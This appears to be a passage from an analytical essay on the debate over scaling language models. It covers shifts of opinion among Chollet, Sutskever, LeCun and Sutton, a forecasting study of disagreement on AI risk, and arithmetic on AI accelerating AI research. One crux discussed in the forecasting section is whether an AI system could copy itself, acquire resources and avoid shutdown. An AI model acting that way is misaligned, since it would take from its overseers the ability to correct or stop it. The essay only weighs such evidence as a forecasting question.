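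François Chollet, who had designed the ARC-AGI tests partly to show what language models lacked, revised his opinion of what AI could do after OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first version of the tests in December 2024. He called the result a surprising and important jump in ability. But he still thought that scaling pretrained models was not enough. He argued that nobody could have got the same result by making GPT-4 bigger, since o3 worked by searching through possible lines of reasoning before it answered.

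All three said results had changed their minds, which supports the explanation that people were responding to evidence. Conformity would have been an unlikely motive for Hofstadter, who had publicly held the opposite view for decades. However, three prominent people are a poor sample, because journalists are more likely to report a famous sceptic's conversion than a sceptic's unchanged view.

Ilya Sutskever, who had done as much as anyone to promote scaling, moved the other way. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that the years from about 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research, in which people tried many ideas on modest computers. An age of scaling followed until about 2025, he said, because GPT-3 and the scaling laws had given companies a low-risk way to build better models by adding data and computation. He thought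 the field was now returning to research, but with much bigger computers.

Sutskever argued that the supply of text is finite. He also doubted that another hundredfold increase in size would transform the models, because they were already so large. He was more troubled by how badly models generalise compared with people. They score well on hard tests, but when asked to fix a bug in a program, they may introduce a second bug and later bring back the first. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

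Doubters could reasonably claim this as support, but he conceded less than the headline about the end of scaling implies. He expected current methods to keep improving and to earn a lot of money, and he never said the earlier bet on scale had been a mistake, so the strong results of 2026, including METR's longer time horizons, don't contradict him. He also had an interest in the conclusion, because his company had far less computing power than OpenAI or Google and needed investors to think that ideas could make up for it. But his new position is close to the one in his 2016 email to Musk, written long before he founded this company.

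### People who did not

Yann LeCun still considers large language models a dead end. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist and started AMI Labs to develop world models, which learn to predict what happens in physical surroundings. He explained the move at a conference in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Meta nevertheless went on to plan capital spending of at least $135 billion for 2026. This case fits the incentive explanation well, since Meta followed its rivals while LeCun kept his opinion.

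LeCun's argument rests partly on a comparison of data, set out in Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*. A typical large model learns from about 20 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, that makes 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain roughly 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 million MB, or 115 terabytes

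LeCun rounds this to about 100. So a small child has seen more data than the largest models have read, and it came from a world where the child could push, drop and climb on things. He concludes that training on more text will not give a model the same understanding of objects, space and cause.

The calculation is a fair reminder that the written record is small, but it is weaker as an argument about intelligence, because the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them. What we see changes little from one moment to the next, whereas people write things down because they aren't obvious. Children blind from birth get none of that visual data and still learn to talk and reason. If models lack data about the physical world, developers could try training similar models on video, so the argument is stronger against relying on text alone than against scaling.

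LeCun has also rejected some proponents' conclusions about danger. According to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he said in October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei "deluded". The risk of extinction is a separate question from whether language models will lead to general intelligence.

Richard Sutton raised a different objection. He told Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns to produce what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system should predict what will happen, act, and learn from being wrong. He argued that imitation gives the model no goal, so it has no basis in experience for judging one answer better than another. Training on mathematics and programming problems partly answers this objection, because the model then tries to reach a correct result. But the model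 stops learning when training ends, so it can work for a thousand customers without getting any better at the job.

LeCun and Sutton have hardly changed their views. Conformity is an unlikely reason, since neither follows the other's research programme and both reject what most of the industry is doing. Their standard of evidence is a better explanation. Both say that the important test is learning from the world, as children and animals do, and a higher score in a mathematics contest has almost no bearing on that. They therefore see the results since 2022 as mostly irrelevant to their objections.

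### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held a long discussion about the risk from AI between people who disagreed about it. Such a discussion should help if people differ because they have never properly heard the other side. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group were 11 specialists suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other people in effective altruism.

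They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video call. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, each group could summarise the other's arguments well by the end. The median forecasts moved like this:

| Group | Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
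| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the two groups' median estimates shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. The odds implied by the concerned median were about 333 times those implied by the sceptical median at the start and 208 times at the end. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios of odds, the gap shrank by only 8 per cent. Some of this narrowing was due to events outside the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

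The study bears only indirectly on scaling, because nobody asked the participants whether larger language models would reach general intelligence. The two groups hardly differed on the nearest question, which was whether AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88 per cent. The groups disagreed about what would follow: how soon AI would far surpass people, whether it would develop goals that led to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

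The researchers had also chosen people for the strength of their disagreement, so the participants were probably harder to persuade than most. People's views often change little in exercises of this kind anyway. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had worked with an opponent on a joint study reported that it had changed someone's beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated.

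The search for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would shift people's views, was more useful for understanding the dispute about scaling. The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 per cent. Questions about progress in many of AI's abilities, and about its near-term economic effects, were expected to close it even less. The disagreement in this group evidently did not depend on either, although people who argue about AI often discuss both.

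Rosenberg and colleagues found one other good predictor of whether participants would change their minds: whether their peers did. This could be conformity, but the researchers thought it more likely that participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign that something surprising had come to light. This is copying, in the terms of the earlier table on agreement, and it can keep two groups disagreeing for a long time if each mainly trusts its own members.

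### Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over

Proponents and doubters who accept the results so far still disagree about four practical questions, including whether reinforcement learning on problems that can be graded automatically also makes models better at work that can't.

Proponents can point to Amodei's account of training on text, in which abilities began to generalize once GPT-2 was trained on a broader collection. Abilities learned from practice tasks may also begin to generalize as companies add more kinds of tasks. The rise in OpenAI's success rates during 2026 is encouraging because it concerns the company's own research rather than a benchmark.

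Doubters can point out that the models failed to design useful evaluations in METR's November tests, and that the performance of OpenAI's agents varied a lot between kinds of research work. Performance would be more even if ability carried over freely from one kind of work to another.

Outsiders can't resolve this from published scores because they don't know which tasks a company used in reinforcement learning, but a company could test it by leaving just one profession, such as law, out of that training for a new model. Experienced lawyers would then judge the work of the old and new models without knowing which was which. If the new model had improved at law about as much as at the subjects included in the training, the proponents would be right. A company might reasonably refuse to handicap its own product, but it could run the experiment on a smaller model.

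### Whether models can learn on the job

A new employee is often of little use for the first few weeks and becomes valuable by learning how the organisation works. A language model's parameters don't change while people use it. It can learn from its prompt, as GPT-3 did with a handful of examples, and it can keep notes for later, but Sutton and Sutskever both think this falls far short of how people learn.

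The proponents' reply is that models may not need to learn as people do. If a model can read every document an employer has before it begins, it may pick up in minutes what takes an employee months. METR's time horizons grew from minutes to many hours without any change in this respect. OpenAI's figures also suggest that mistakes don't pile up as fast as one might fear. Suppose an agent had a constant chance of going irretrievably wrong in each hour of a task. Doubling the length would then square its success rate, and agents that completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks would complete about

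0.46² ≈ 0.21

or 21 per cent, of tasks twice as long. In fact they completed 35 per cent. OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over, however, and may have chosen easier ones when the work was long.

Eight hours is also only one working day, while the doubters' claim is about months of work, over which an employee learns much that is never written down. Nobody has published good evidence for either side over that length of time. An employer could produce it by keeping a model in one role for six months, with whatever notes and memory its makers can provide, and then comparing it with a fresh copy given the same official documents on the day of the test. If the experienced copy did much better, that would show it had learned on the job. If the two did equally well and both did worse than a person with six months' experience, the doubters' objection would stand.

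### How quickly firms adopt AI

AWS's revenue grew by 39 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $46 billion, according to Finance.ua. Jassy says that customers who spend on AI also buy more ordinary computing, storage and networking, which suggests that at least some of them are connecting AI to the systems they already run. People who expected slow adoption did not generally predict growth this fast.

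But the cloud companies' customers include AI developers such as Anthropic, which rent computers to train and run their own models. Part of the growth therefore comes from spending within the AI industry and isn't evidence of demand from hospitals or insurance firms. Even when an insurance firm does buy AI, Narayanan and Kapoor, who called AI a normal technology, would expect large effects only after the firm reorganised its work. Google's difficulty in earning as much from AI answers as from links is a small example of how use can grow faster than profit.

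Output per hour of work is a better measure than revenue, because firms can pay for a tool for years before it makes them more productive. If AI is spreading as fast as proponents believe, firms that adopted it early should become clearly more productive than similar firms that did not, and the gap should keep growing as they reorganise. For the economy as a whole, Ramani and Wang have supplied a standard of trend growth in income per person above 3 per cent a year in the most advanced economy. Several years of such growth would be hard to dismiss. If it has not appeared by 2030, that would count heavily against the fast view of adoption, though not against the models' abilities.

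### Whether AI speeds up AI research enough to compound

The last dispute, over whether AI will speed up AI research, matters most for the near future. If it does, better models will arrive sooner and may speed up the research again, which could make the other disputes irrelevant.

Whether this compounds depends on two quantities. Suppose each doubling of the models' ability multiplies the research that a laboratory can do by a, and the next doubling requires b times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes b/a times as long as the one before. The table starts with a doubling that takes 12 months:

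| a | b | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 14.4 months | 17.3 months |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 10 months | 8.3 months |

AI helps with the research in every row, but progress accelerates only in the last one. Evidence that AI is useful to researchers is therefore not yet evidence that progress is compounding. How much harder each advance is than the one before, which b measures, matters as much as a.

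Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These two findings are compatible. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, and the rest proceeds as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

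1 / (1 − f + f/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |

At 26 per cent, the pace of progress couldn't double however fast Claude worked. The formula makes two rough assumptions, that the index measures a share of working time and that the parts of the work can't overlap. AI may also help with work that people lead, or make it practical to run experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried. Still, the arithmetic explains how Claude's share could rise so steeply without a visible leap in progress. It also explains why proponents watch the trend in the index so closely, since the share could soon reach the levels in the last two rows if it keeps growing.

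METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which is harder to reconcile with the index. The estimate's confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes a doubling, so METR does not contradict the company. But even the bottom of the interval is above 1.35, and Claude led far less than 26 per cent of the work for much of the period. If METR is right that most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI, then AI must have helped mostly with work that people still led. Otherwise the company's test scores exaggerate the improvement, which METR thought possible.

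Ramez Naam takes the second possibility more seriously. He gives more weight to the slow improvement in OpenAI's record on real research tasks than to test scores, and he attributes much of the recent acceleration to spending and other inputs. His case about the present is strong, because a laboratory whose research was compounding should be getting visibly better at research. But a few months of results from one company can't show where a share that was below 1 per cent in February will be in two years.

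This is hard to settle because everything has been growing at once. Companies are increasing their spending by about 70 per cent a year, so faster progress could come from the money or from AI's own contribution. Researchers could tell the two apart if spending slowed, which could happen within a few years because three of the four largest spenders now spend more cash than they generate. The evidence for AI's contribution would be an agreed measure of research ability, based on tasks the laboratories did not choose, that doubled twice in a row. The second doubling would have to take less time than the first, even though computing and staff grew more slowly.
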